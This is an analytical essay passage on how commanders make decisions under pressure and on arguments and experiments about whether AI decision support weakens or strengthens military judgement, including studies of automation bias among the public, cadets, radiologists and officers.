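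In these respects a brigade commander is more like the wildfire commanders than like the lieutenant on the overpass. Taynor and colleagues caution that wildfire command does not match military command exactly, but their results suggest that commanders may make a smaller share of their decisions by recognition as they rise in rank and more of their work consists of allocating resources and dealing with other organisations.

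They also summarise an earlier study by Roberta Calderwood, Beth Crandall and Klein, which compared very experienced fire commanders with relatively inexperienced ones. The less experienced officers spent more effort weighing options and relied less on recognition. When officers deliberated, they thought more often about what kind of situation they faced than about which action to choose.

To rely less on commanders' memory, Sabrina Cohen-Hatton, Philip Butler and Robert Honey fitted helmet cameras to incident commanders from six UK fire services and recorded 33 incidents for *An Investigation of Operational Decision Making in Situ* (2015). They coded the film and played it back to the commanders, who explained their decisions as they watched. British guidance at the time assumed that commanders assess the situation, make a plan and then carry it out. On film, most commanders went straight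 from assessing the situation to acting.

The film supports the main finding of the interviews, that commanders often act without weighing alternatives. It gives less support to the claim that they mentally simulate an action before ordering it, since the researchers found little evidence of commanders thinking ahead about consequences. This is compatible with the recognition-primed model, in which a commander can skip the simulation when the case looks typical. But mental simulation may be less common in ordinary incidents than in the difficult ones that officers choose to describe to an interviewer.

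### How far to trust the accounts

Psychologists had good reason to doubt what people say about their own thinking. In 1977 Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reviewed laboratory experiments in which people were often unaware of what had influenced their responses. A fire officer who remembers acting at once could be leaving out a quick comparison of options, or telling the story the way firefighters usually tell such stories.

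Klein and colleagues replied that they had asked officers to recreate what they saw, heard and thought at a particular moment, and had avoided asking why they acted. Research on workplace incidents also suggested that people remember unusual events more accurately than routine ones. The officers had not simply agreed with the interviewers either, and firmly denied having considered options that interviewers suggested. Klein's team still presented the interviews as a source of hypotheses, not as firm evidence for the model.

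This reply deals fairly well with the worry about leading questions, but it cannot rule out comparisons made too quickly to be remembered. The percentages also depend on how the researchers counted decisions. If they had included more moments at which only a novice would have seen a choice, the share of decisions with any comparison would have been smaller still. The exact figure of 12 per cent therefore matters less than the broad pattern, which later studies of other commanders also found.

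Researchers mostly identified experts by rank, years of service or reputation, and some fire departments chose which officers the team could meet. Klein and MacGregor (1988), in *Knowledge Elicitation of Recognition-Primed Decision Making*, a guide to the interview method, acknowledge that rank and years of service do not always match performance, and that junior people with better skills may never get the chance to show them. Researchers in the wildfire and Aegis studies also chose experienced people, so their findings can describe how such people decide but cannot show that deciding this way made them good.

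The fireground team did not score the decisions either. It aimed to study how officers decided, and it included some incidents with clear errors of judgement. An officer's account of having recognised a situation therefore does not show that the decision was sound. Kahneman and Klein's two conditions are a better guide to whether it was.

Chess allows a more direct test of the quality of first ideas. In 1995 Klein and three colleagues found that the first moves that came to players' minds were much better than chance, and other researchers later replicated the result. This supports the claim that an expert's first idea is often good enough. But chess players can see the whole position, so the result is weak evidence about commanders who have misread the situation.

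### What the findings mean for decision aids

In *Decision Making in Action* (Klein, Orasanu and colleagues, 1993), Judith Orasanu and Terry Connolly criticise most decision research before the 1980s for concentrating on the moment of choice, in which a person surveys a fixed set of options and picks the best. They argue that this focus explains why the research was hard to apply to real emergencies. A decision aid designed on the same assumption would list options and score them.

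Klein and colleagues predicted that commanders under time pressure would ignore such an aid or do worse with it, and that an aid that helped them understand the situation would improve their performance. Their interviews could not test this prediction, and they noted that it might depend on the user's experience and style of thinking. Klein (1993), in *Naturalistic Decision Making*, applied the idea to engineering, advising designers to find out which decisions are hard and which cues experts use before they design the display. Designers usually receive a description of the task, such as protecting an aircraft, but not of the judgement behind it, such as whether a friendly fighter can reach the nearest threat in time. The US Navy took a similar approach in its programme on tactical decisions under stress (TADMUS), for which Hutchins, Morrison and Kelly describe a decision aid meant to fit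 the way officers think.

In one of the fireground incidents, a captain answered a call about a basement fire in a four-storey apartment building and saw no smoke from the front. In the basement he found flames climbing a laundry chute. He assumed that the fire had only just started and set out to stop it near the second floor. Crews went to the first, second and third floors in turn, and each found that the fire had already spread past that floor. The captain then saw flames on the fourth-floor landing, called for more crews and switched to evacuating the building. About twenty people got out.

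The captain did not know how high the fire had climbed. Temperature readings from each floor could have changed his plan at once, but a program that ranked ways of attacking the fire would have helped little if it had started from his wrong estimate of the fire's height. A list that included evacuating the building could still have reminded him of that option, which he had not thought of at the start.

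The case against listing options is weaker for a brigade staff with twelve hours to plan a river crossing. The pumping-station fire suggests that commanders compare options when nothing in their experience fits, and the wildfire study found that they also do so for organisational questions. In both cases, a planning program could help by drafting several plans. But a commander who already has a plan in mind may give the alternatives little attention, much as Brender says staffs do when they present a directed plan with two throwaway alternatives.

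Tools that show the situation also have a weakness, because somebody has to decide in advance what they should show. The captain in the burning house noticed the quiet because he habitually left the ear flaps of his mask open. If engineers had asked him which cues to display, he might have mentioned heat, smoke and water but not the quiet, since he could only call what he had noticed a sixth sense. The resulting display might have shown the fire on the ground floor accurately and given no sign of the one beneath it.

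## Arguments that AI will weaken or strengthen judgement

A display that leaves out the decisive cue can mislead a commander in the moment. Some writers also fear that years of work with such tools will erode the judgement a commander would need to notice the omission. Others expect AI to improve commanders' judgement. Most of these writers reason from other kinds of work or from how armies organise themselves, so their claims are hypotheses, and each depends on at least one assumption that only evidence can confirm or refute.

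### Taking over from the machine

The best-known argument that AI will weaken judgement comes from work on industrial automation. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) considered plants where a computer ran the process and a human operator stood by in case something went wrong. Bainbridge observed that designers automate whatever they can and leave the rest to the operator, who therefore has to handle the hardest cases with the least practice.

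An experienced operator moves a process to a new level smoothly with a few adjustments, while an inexperienced one overcorrects, so the readings swing above and below the target. Bainbridge argued that after a long time monitoring the computer, a formerly experienced operator may perform like an inexperienced one. That operator will also find it hard to tell whether the swings come from a fault in the plant or from overcorrection.

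Knowledge of how a plant behaves fades too, because people recall best what they use often. Bainbridge thought that operators develop such knowledge only by using it and seeing the results, so classroom lessons alone would not be enough. She reported a concern that the people then supervising automated plants relied on skills from their years of manual control, which later generations would not have.

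Even a fully skilled operator needs time to catch up before taking over. Manual operators sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. By the time they took over, they had worked out what was likely to happen and what they might do about it. An operator who has to take over suddenly hasn't done this preparation.

The colonel whose link fails on the night of a river crossing could be in the same position. Apart from any decline in skill, the colonel may lack a detailed understanding of this river and this enemy, because the software did the mission analysis. Practice on other rivers would not provide that understanding. The colonel would need to have taken part in the analysis, or to have several hours to redo it.

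Bainbridge's reasoning applies to command only if the software takes over work that maintained the commander's judgement. Plant operators controlled the process on every shift, so automation removed thousands of repetitions. A brigade commander may plan an opposed crossing only a few times in a career, and so has less practice to lose. Bainbridge did not think that leaving the choice with a person, as decision support does, solved the problem. She thought people who follow a computer's advice act more slowly and less coherently than people who work out the actions themselves, and get no practice in being "intelligent". Only measurement can show whether commanders' judgement declines in this way and how fast. Research on other skills has found signs of loss among doctors who perform colonoscopies and of gains among Go players.

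### What the screen leaves out

*The Triage Trap* (Talbert, 2026) describes a danger that can arise even if nobody loses skill. Talbert is a US Army Reserve officer and data scientist who supports US Special Operations Command. In his opening example, software marks a single building on a targeting screen while the aircraft overhead have only minutes of fuel left. The commander could in principle strike something else or nothing, but the screen highlights only that building.

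Talbert distinguishes the "triage trap" from automation bias, which means following a machine's advice, or failing to act because it gave no warning, when other available evidence shows the machine to be wrong. A commander with automation bias sees several plausible targets and picks the wrong one because the machine recommended it. In the triage trap, the commander never sees the other targets. Training people to be sceptical may reduce automation bias, but it cannot help them weigh options they have not seen.

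This argument concerns today's decision, and it becomes an argument about the erosion of judgement only if commanders also learn patterns from what the screen shows. An officer who spends ten years looking at the detections that software ranked highest would have little chance to learn from the ones it ranked low. An incident from a training exercise in which Talbert played on the enemy side suggests what could be lost. Software monitoring a hotel's cameras lost track of a role-player who left by a side exit with a lowered head and a simple disguise, and it gave priority to feeds with more confident matches. After another sensor suggested that the person had gone, an analyst rewound the footage by hand and recognised an uneven walk. Talbert offers the incident only as an illustration, but the analyst needed both the original footage and an eye for how people walk to correct the software.

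Human staffs filter information too, for instance when they pad out a directed plan with throwaway options. Talbert's argument therefore needs evidence that software hides more than a staff does, or hides more important things. There are two reasons to suspect that it might. A commander can ask an intelligence officer what the briefing left out, but may not be able to ask a program. Different officers also overlook different things, whereas a program makes the same omission in every headquarters that uses it, so an enemy who discovers what it ranks low can exploit the gap in all of them.

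Talbert mostly blames institutions. He argues that a unit that rewards speed will narrow its own options, and that software only makes this faster. He wants doctrine to specify when a system must show competing explanations, alternative targets or its own uncertainty. He also wants questioning a target to be as easy as approving it, since people will tend to approve if approval takes one click and a challenge takes five. He accepts that these measures require time and staff, and that some would be impractical in a missile defence lasting seconds.

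### Feedback and apprenticeship

AI support can weaken the feedback commanders need to develop skilled intuition, even when the advice is good. Suppose a commander favours the southern crossing site, the software recommends the northern one, and the brigade crosses successfully in the north. The commander learns that the northern site worked, but not whether the southern one would have failed. After twenty such cases, the commander may be no better at choosing sites and may not realise it. A commander who reads the recommendation before forming a view learns even less, because they have no choice of their own to compare with the outcome.

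Commanders have never had complete feedback, but those who act on their own plans see how the plans turn out. How much they would lose by relying on AI depends on how much they used to learn from the results. Rulers who guess whether an enemy government will yield get so little useful feedback that software could hardly reduce it. Fire officers learn a good deal from seeing which floors give way, and a device that always ordered crews out early would deprive them of some of those lessons. If this argument is right, AI will do the most harm where intuition now deserves the most trust.

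The apprenticeship argument is that AI could weaken the judgement of future commanders. Officers usually reach senior command after years on other people's staffs, where they track fuel, map enemy positions and draft parts of plans. If this work teaches judgement, and software takes it over or armies cut the posts, fewer officers will have that judgement when they take command. The shortage could take ten or twenty years to appear, because commanders until then would have learned by doing the staff work themselves.

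*How AI Could Hollow Out the U.S. Military* (2026), an essay in Foreign Affairs by Emelia Probasco, examines what AI could do to human judgement as the Pentagon brings more capable systems into operations and training, according to a notice from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Probasco works at CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, and was one of the researchers behind *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*.

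The apprenticeship argument assumes that routine staff work teaches judgement, which is doubtful. In War on the Rocks' *Automating the Action Officer*, a former Pentagon action officer, one of the staff who write papers, make charts and coordinate between offices, argues that agencies can automate much of this work, but warns that too much automation would weaken the workforce's critical thinking and break the chain of human accountability. Richards and Arrington (2026), in *The Machine Staff*, hold that collecting data and assembling briefings take up a large share of staff hours without drawing on anyone's judgement. If so, a captain loses little practice in judgement when software does these tasks.

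Other staff work is harder to classify. Each section of a headquarters keeps a running estimate, a constantly updated assessment that turns raw information into a conclusion the commander can use. Richards and Arrington recommend starting with AI here. But a young officer probably learns more from deciding which of forty reports changes the estimate than from formatting a chart, so the most attractive task to automate may also be one of the most instructive. The current system of learning through staff work also has failings. Richards and Arrington cite an Army finding that commanders routinely leave briefings without the knowledge they need because staffs give them unrefined data.

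In *AI and Critical Thinking*, Hoffman (2026) worries that students who rely heavily on generative AI will enter the armed forces with "flabby thinking" and be less able to question what a machine tells them. Augier and Porchia, in *AI in Military Education*, describe a similar risk that learners in the classroom will leave the mental effort to AI and mistake good short-term performance for learning. Both risks depend on how students use the tools.

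### Similar plans and safe choices

Michael Hay, an Army research psychologist, argues in an essay for the Modern War Institute that people who use generative AI may each produce more polished work while their solutions become more alike. Units that plan this way would be easier for an enemy to predict. A stronger version of the claim is that officers who learn from the same language models come to reason alike even when they are not using them. Similar documents would not be enough to prove this, because people can reach the same wording by different reasoning or copy it with little thought.

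Armies also make their staffs alike on purpose. American brigades follow the same seven-step planning process so that officers can move between units and understand one another's orders. To support the claim that language models make staffs more predictable, researchers would have to compare the plans of staffs that use a model with those of staffs that share only a doctrine, and test whether an opponent can predict the first group's plans more easily.

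Hoffman, by contrast, suggests that a good language model could play an opponent and so challenge groupthink among officers, who tend to defer to rank and share a common background. He and Hay could both be right, because a model might widen the range of ideas within one headquarters while making ideas more alike across many headquarters.

Hay also describes a career incentive that could lead commanders to follow a machine they do not believe. Commanders who trust their own experience and are wrong may look reckless, while those who follow the software and are wrong can say they used the most advanced tool available. Officers who respond to this incentive will override the machine less often than they think they should, and will get less practice at disagreeing with it. Talbert makes the related point that no screen design can protect judgement if the institution punishes people for exercising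 it.

The incentive depends on how boards of inquiry and promotion boards assign blame. They could as easily censure an officer who approved a bad target without checking it. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, expects armed forces to make rules that hold commanders and operators responsible for accidents with autonomous systems, as they already do when ships run aground. Such rules would weaken the excuse, provided officers saw them enforced.

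### How AI could strengthen judgement

The simplest argument that AI will strengthen judgement is that it frees time for the hard part of the job. Kahn writes that "in a perfect world" it could let people spend more of their time on higher-level choices, such as whether an attack complies with the law of war. *AI Is Set to Radically Transform Military Command Structures* predicts that staffs will use the hours they now spend on slides to ask "what if" questions about how a plan might go wrong.

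AI decision support can improve judgement by saving time only if the software does save time, the staff keeps that time, and officers become better judges by spending it on hard questions. The second condition is the most doubtful, because commanders can use the time to act faster instead. For example, *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that US Central Command used the Maven system to generate and rank roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran. Bainbridge warned that taking away the easy parts of a task can make the difficult parts harder. A planner who has personally checked river depths may ask better "what if" questions than one who has only read a summary.

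AI could also supply more practice than a career does, like the fifty simulated crossings that software might offer a young captain. Software can organise feedback too. *Homo Post Machina* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), by Nathan Fry and Daniel Yeboah, describes a phone application that evaluators used to score squad leaders during a week of exercises. Each leader received two to four evaluations of 20 to 40 scored points, and commanders could see by the evening which skills were weak across the battalion. Fry commands an infantry battalion in the Vermont National Guard and runs a company that works on leader performance, so he has a commercial interest in the idea. He and Yeboah want AI to find patterns in such records so that mentors can give advice more often, but they oppose automating the mentoring itself.

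Such practice builds sound intuition only if the patterns in the simulator also hold in war. Clausewitz, as Sumida reads him, distrusted invented cases for this reason. A simulator can represent rafts and currents fairly well, but officers who face a simulated enemy commander a thousand times may become expert at beating the simulator rather than a real enemy. Bainbridge saw the same limit in industrial training, since nobody can simulate a fault that nobody has foreseen. She recommended teaching general strategies for unfamiliar problems instead of set responses.

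Hoffman expects AI to warn commanders when a critical assumption no longer holds or when they have overlooked a risk. This could be valuable because commanders cannot tell by feel which of their intuitions are wrong. But alerts will correct those intuitions only if the alerts are usually right and commanders take them seriously. Where someone has checked intuitions against outcomes, as the training school did with Kahneman's assessments of officer candidates, software could show an officer how often a favourite hunch has been right. Without such records, as with predictions of the enemy's next move, commanders have only the software's assessment to weigh against their own.

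Unfamiliar options raise a similar difficulty. If a program had reminded the lieutenant on the overpass to use a rope, he could have judged the suggestion quickly because he knew ropes. *AI Is Set to Radically Transform Military Command Structures* envisages staffs that vary the key assumptions to produce a wider menu of plans, some of which the commander will never have seen carried out. Recognition is of little use in judging those plans, so the commander has to reason about them slowly, and may do this badly or just pick the most familiar one.

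*Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines* (2022) argues instead that AI makes human judgement more important. It draws on the American strategist John Boyd, who described decision-making as a loop of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. When orienting, people interpret what they see through their experience and culture. The article maintains that machine predictions deteriorate when data are scarce, politicised or deliberately false, and that machines cannot supply a commander's intentions or moral leadership. It concludes that forces will need commanders' intuition and flexibility more as they come to depend on AI. The article predates today's language models, so its claims about what machines cannot do need fresh testing. Even if those claims hold, they do not show that commanders will have the judgement they need. If the arguments that AI erodes judgement are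 also correct, commanders' judgement would weaken as it became more necessary.

Richards and Arrington propose to meet that need with smaller staffs, shrinking the part of a headquarters that produces information and largely keeping the part that coordinates it and answers for it. Such a staff could move and hide more easily, and would emit fewer radio signals that an enemy could detect. Its officers would spend less time building analyses and more time questioning them. Richards and Arrington want the Pentagon to try this in one designated headquarters.

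Richards and Arrington expect more expertise per officer, but removing a staff's least experienced members would raise that average without improving anyone's judgement. The remaining officers would still have risen through the kind of junior posts that the plan would cut. Bainbridge's argument about supervision also applies. If a headquarters installs software because it analyses better than officers do, the officers have little basis for deciding when to overrule it. She thought that people can monitor a computer's decisions in detail only if it uses methods and works at a speed they can follow, even when this is less efficient. Richards and Arrington themselves warn that officers may trust polished work they cannot easily check, that staffs may forget how to plan without machines, and that a small staff has fewer people in reserve when a section chief is lost or a network fails.

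### What depends on how people use a tool

Some of these effects follow from any tool that does a person's work. Officers who stop doing a task get less practice at it, however good the software is, unless their training makes up for it. Bainbridge suggested that operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or train on a simulator if managers would not accept that. She concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because operators so rarely have to intervene. Armies would face the same problem with a very good planning tool. Officers would seldom have cause to override it, and whoever controls the training budget would see little reason to pay for exercises without it. Filtering is also unavoidable once sensors produce more than people can look at, although designers can choose whether users can retrieve what was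 filtered out.

Other effects depend on whether the commander or the software goes first. If commanders commit to a plan before they see the software's, they keep practising and can compare their own judgement with what happens. Staffs using the same software also start from different ideas. The software can then point out errors in the commander's plan. Talbert proposes a more limited version, in which the system shows its recommendation but hides its confidence score until the analyst has recorded a judgement. Hiding the recommendation as well would preserve more of the practice.

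Making a plan before seeing the AI's recommendation takes time, and commanders who have committed to a plan may give little attention to an unfamiliar alternative. Bainbridge cites a case in which computer assistance made performance worse because the operators made the decisions anyway and checking the computer added to their work. Commanders under fire would have good reason to skip making their own plan first, so they might not follow a peacetime rule in war.

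The arguments that AI will strengthen judgement depend even more on deliberate choices, since someone has to protect the saved time, schedule the practice and keep records of who was right. Kahn thinks armed forces are unusually able to do this, because they control their users through testing, doctrine and training. She also gives an example where they were right to give up human control. The US Navy tells F/A-18 pilots to keep their hands off the stick during a catapult launch, because the flight computer sets the angle more reliably than they can. That computer is on board the aircraft, whereas a brigade's planning software may depend on a network that the enemy is trying to jam, so a colonel has more reason than the pilot to keep the skill the software has taken over.

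## Experiments on when people follow machine advice

An army that lets software recommend and a person decide relies on that person to accept good recommendations and reject bad ones. Psychologists first tested this in aviation, where Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka studied automated aids in the 1990s and distinguished two kinds of error. A person makes an error of omission by failing to act because the machine gave no warning. A brigade at a river would do this if it left a wood on the far bank unsearched because the software had marked nothing there. A person makes an error of commission by acting on machine advice that is wrong, as the brigade would if it shelled a farm that the software had labelled a gun position, although a patrol had just found the farm empty.

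Automation bias covers both errors, and algorithm aversion is the opposite problem. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives the Vincennes as an example of aversion. They say the ship's Aegis system correctly identified the Iranian aircraft as an airliner, but the crew overrode it.

How often people follow advice does not show whether they rely on it too much or too little. Suppose software picks the better of two crossing sites in 90 cases out of 100, and a colonel working alone does so in 70. If the colonel cannot tell which ten recommendations are bad, the best policy is to follow all 100 and be wrong ten times, without any bias. To test for automation bias, researchers have to give people evidence that could expose the bad advice, then count how often people still follow it.

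### Knowledge of AI and willingness to switch

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; journal version 2024) reports the largest experiment in a military setting, which tested about 9,000 members of the public, all adults, in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and decided whether each was friendly or hostile. They practised five times with no time limit and learned after each attempt whether they were right. In the ten real rounds that followed, they had 10 or 7 seconds and could see only part of the aircraft.

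After most answers, participants received a second opinion and could change their minds. The adviser was an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and either had "extensive testing and training" or was still being tested. Chance determined whether the advice was right.

Participants changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from an algorithm, the rate depended on their background in AI. Horowitz and Kahn scored this background from a short quiz, how much participants had heard or read about AI, and their experience with programming and AI applications. People with the least background changed their answer about 20 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent of the time for people with a moderate background and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute this pattern to overconfidence among beginners. They argue that people who know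 nothing about AI are wary of it, those who know a little overrate it, and those who know a lot understand its limits.

The curve is weaker evidence of over-reliance than this explanation suggests, because Horowitz and Kahn counted every change of answer, including those that corrected a mistake. People at the top of the scale might have switched less because they recognised bad advice or because they ignored good advice. That end of the curve is also based on few people, since only 25 participants answered both quiz questions correctly.

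Among people who had got fewer than three practice aircraft right, Horowitz and Kahn compared changes that fixed an error with changes that made a right answer wrong. The share that fixed an error rose from about 50 per cent to nearly 70 per cent as background in AI increased. This supports the idea that knowing about AI helps people use it well, at least when they are poor at the task itself.

Skill at the task mattered about as much as knowledge of AI. After advice from an algorithm, participants who misidentified every practice aircraft changed their answers more than 25 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for those with perfect practice scores. This makes sense, because people who can identify the aircraft themselves need less help.

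Horowitz and Kahn defend using members of the public as participants by arguing that fairly junior personnel identify aircraft, and that nothing suggests they would do it differently from anyone else. The argument is reasonable for this task, but the choice of participants limits what the results show about commanders. Participants had learned to recognise the aircraft a few minutes earlier, so they had no expert intuition for the advice to override.

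### Cadets at West Point

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin repeated the experiment in May 2025 with cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point, which trains future Army officers. They invited 529 cadets from a compulsory international relations course, which gave a tiny bonus mark for taking part, and 236 completed the survey. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier experiment who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

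Participants again compared the taper of the wings, the shape of the wing tips and the shape of the tail with a guide. Eight of the nine conditions came from combining the type of adviser (algorithm or human), its level of testing (extensive or unfinished) and its advice (right or wrong). In the ninth, participants learned that their team could not reach them, and their first answer stood.

Kahn and colleagues measured automation bias only in the easier rounds with advice from an algorithm, because participants could check the advice against the picture there. Cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9 per cent of these trials and members of the public in 9.0 per cent. Cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4 per cent of trials and the public in 45.1 per cent.

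Kahn and colleagues also used a regression, which compares groups while adjusting for other differences between them, to estimate how often people followed wrong advice. The estimates were 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public. These are about twice the earlier figures because the regression used only trials with wrong advice, while the earlier figures also counted trials with right advice, in which nobody could make this mistake. The cadets made 20 such errors in 516 trials. If the advice was wrong in about half of those trials, the rate was 20 out of 258, or just under 8 per cent, which is close to the regression estimate. The regression figures are therefore the better guide to how often people follow a machine when it is wrong.

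Similar arithmetic casts doubt on the figures for algorithm aversion. The cadets can have received correct advice in only about 258 trials, yet Kahn and colleagues counted 229 rejections of it, or nearly nine in ten. Cadets who had identified 77 per cent of the aircraft correctly in practice cannot have disagreed with correct advice that often. The count almost certainly includes cadets who had already given the right answer, saw that the algorithm agreed and kept their answer. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the machine from confidence in one's own answer. Their conclusion that people reject correct advice much more often than they accept wrong advice depends on this count and is therefore unreliable.

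The lower rate of automation bias among cadets is better supported. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI helped cause it, though they say they cannot prove this. West Point teaches all its cadets about AI and working with machines. If this explanation is right, it supports Kahn's earlier argument that doctrine and training can shape how members of the armed forces use software.

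Some of the results fit this reading. The gap remained after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores, background in AI, trust in AI, sex and age. Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often for an adviser labelled well tested as for one labelled unfinished, while the young people in the public sample hardly distinguished between the two. But responding to the label did not help cadets, because well-tested advisers were, by design, wrong as often as the others.

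Other explanations are at least as plausible. Members of the public got 52 per cent of the practice aircraft right, about what guessing would produce with two possible answers. People who are guessing lose nothing by taking advice, whereas most cadets could identify the aircraft themselves. The regression adjusts for this difference using only five untimed practice rounds, which are a rough measure of skill at identifying half-hidden aircraft in seconds. Cadets also changed their answers about as rarely for human analysts as for algorithms, which seems better explained by trust in their own eyes than by a learned caution about AI in particular.

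The public sample dates from 2022 and the cadet sample from 2025. Kahn and colleagues argue that the average person's knowledge of AI has changed little since 2022, but they accept that some of the cadets' higher scores reflect greater exposure to AI tools. The cadets came from one selective American academy and the public from nine countries, so the difference may have existed before the cadets received any military education. If lessons about AI explained the gap, background in AI should have predicted who followed wrong advice, but it was not a significant predictor in the regression.

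A better test of the effect of military education would compare new cadets with those about to graduate, or test the same cadets before and after a course on AI. Testing students at another selective American university in the same month would also help. Even a clear result would be about people with an average age of 22, none of them an experienced commander.

### When experts see wrong advice

Radiologists have the long, specialised experience that the cadets lacked. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on the standard scale for suspected breast cancer. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating. The radiologists believed that a new AI product had made the suggestions, but the researchers had written them. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the system seem credible, and 12 of the next 40 were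 wrong.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, reports that the least experienced radiologists rated 79.7 per cent of mammograms correctly when the AI suggestion was right and 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. The figures were 81.3 and 24.8 per cent for moderately experienced radiologists, and 82.3 and 45.5 per cent for very experienced ones. Experience gave some protection, but even the most experienced group rated more than half of the mammograms incorrectly when the suggestion was wrong.

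These figures do not show how often radiologists err in practice. The review notes that the system was simulated, so the experiment measured how readers respond to what they think is an algorithm. A run of ten correct suggestions may also have made the readers more trusting. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people make more errors of this kind with an aid that is always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. If so, improving a military system could make its remaining errors harder for users to catch.

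The protection that experience gives also varies with the task. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for bulging blood vessels in brain scans, some of which an AI tool had wrongly marked as suspicious. In 30 readings of the wrongly marked scans, inexperienced readers judged the scan unremarkable 19 times without the AI but only 7 times with it. Very experienced readers did so 19 times out of 30 both with and without it. With so few readers in each group, this is weak evidence that experts are immune, but it is a reason not to treat the mammography result as a general rule.

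Errors of omission could not occur in the West Point experiment, because participants could reconsider only after an adviser had given an opinion. *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a trade press article from AuntMinnie, describes an example from radiology. When the AI failed to flag cancers, the typical radiologist's detection rate fell from 71 to 39 per cent. The radiologists' eyes also settled on the cancers less often and for less time, which suggests that the missing flags affected where they looked as well as what they concluded.

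Commanders probably have less protection than these radiologists, because they have far fewer comparable cases to learn from and so have less reason to be sure that the machine is wrong. But a colonel usually has hours and a staff to question the recommendation. The cadets gave their own answer before they saw any advice, and judging by their results, this may be another safeguard.

### Officers and the decision to strike

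Experiments with serving military personnel have found more reluctance to rely on AI than the radiology results would suggest. *Black Box Warfare* (2026) describes tests with a detailed replica of an AI decision-support system for military targeting. The two experiments involved 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract quoted by Schneier (2026) in *AI for Military Support*. Shereshevsky (2026), who ran them with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, describes the work in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the software, especially if the strike would cause heavy harm to civilians. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias.

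Shereshevsky argues that legal and ethical writers should test their common assumption that people will defer to a targeting system. He also says that a single study has clear limitations. One is that a lower rate of approval does not show whether participants turned down good strikes or bad ones. Preferring a human source to a machine is a mistake only if the machine is at least as reliable.

The gap between the two sources disappeared when participants received more detailed information. This may be because explanations lead to more thoughtful evaluation, as the abstract suggests, but explanations can also persuade people without helping them to judge. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found explanations can increase misplaced trust when they are too simple or too demanding, especially among people who know little about AI. To settle this, researchers would have to attach explanations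 to both sound and unsound recommendations and see whether officers became better at telling the sound recommendations from the unsound ones.

The officers' caution and the radiologists' deference may both be real. An officer who follows a recommendation to strike does something irreversible, and people tend to blame harmful actions more than harmful failures to act. A radiologist who accepts a scan with nothing marked on it takes no action. If this difference matters, officers might question a machine that nominates a target but not one that leaves a hostile position off the map. No experiment described here tested both cases in the same group of officers.

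Some experiments suggest that a decision aid may have little influence. In 2024 researchers at the University of New South Wales in Canberra gave people simulated battlefield situations in which they chose whether to shoot, with or without software that labelled objects on the screen. Writing for the Australian Army Research Centre, they questioned the assumption, shared by optimists and pessimists, that soldiers will pay attention to such tools.

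The evidence closest to senior commanders comes from a survey of what officers say they would trust. In October 2023, Lushenko (*AI, trust, and the war room*, 2026) surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, the group from which the US forces draw their generals and admirals. Most were between 36 and 55. He used a conjoint survey, in which a researcher describes an invented product, varies several features at random and calculates how much each one changes people's ratings. Each officer rated nine versions of an AI-enabled technology that the US Army might use in a large war. The features included its precision, how independent it was of human control, how many civilians it killed and how many soldiers it saved.

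Officers' average trust, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.70 for the most precise systems and 0.59 for the least precise. It was 0.68 when people and machines shared control and 0.59 under full autonomy. Civilian deaths had the largest effect, with trust falling to 0.47 for the systems that killed the most civilians. Officers also trusted systems under American or international regulation more than unregulated ones. Whether the system operated on the ground, in the air or in space made little difference, as did whether China or Russia had adopted it. One officer wrote that they would never fully trust AI, no matter how good it was.

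Lushenko takes these results as evidence that officers do not defer to machines uncritically. The results do show that officers' stated trust depends on sensible considerations. But the survey told officers how precise the system was and how many people it would kill, which a commander does not know when a recommendation appears on a screen. It also asked mostly about equipment for use in battle, while the article is about strategic decisions such as whether to escalate a crisis. Lushenko argues that attitudes carry over from one level of war to another, and suggests how researchers who disagree could test this.

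Stated trust may not predict behaviour either. In an earlier article, *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies* (2023), Lushenko warned that officers can approve using systems they do not trust. One possible reason, drawn from Hay's argument about careers, is that officers may find it easier to defend following the software than overruling it. A survey of private opinions would miss that pressure, as would an anonymous experiment in which nobody has to answer for the decision.

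### Chatbots, puzzles and lasting skill

Staff officers who use language models to draft plans differ from the cadets in that they choose when to ask for help and receive fluent prose. Shaw and Nave (2026) studied a similar situation at the Wharton business school in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*. In three experiments, 1,372 participants solved reasoning problems adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions have a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known example, a bat and a ball together cost $1.10 and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

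Participants with access to an AI assistant did better than those without it when its answers were right, and worse when they were wrong. Shaw and Nave call the underlying behaviour "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt a machine's output with little scrutiny instead of using their first hunch or careful thought. They regard AI as a third system of thinking alongside intuition and deliberation.

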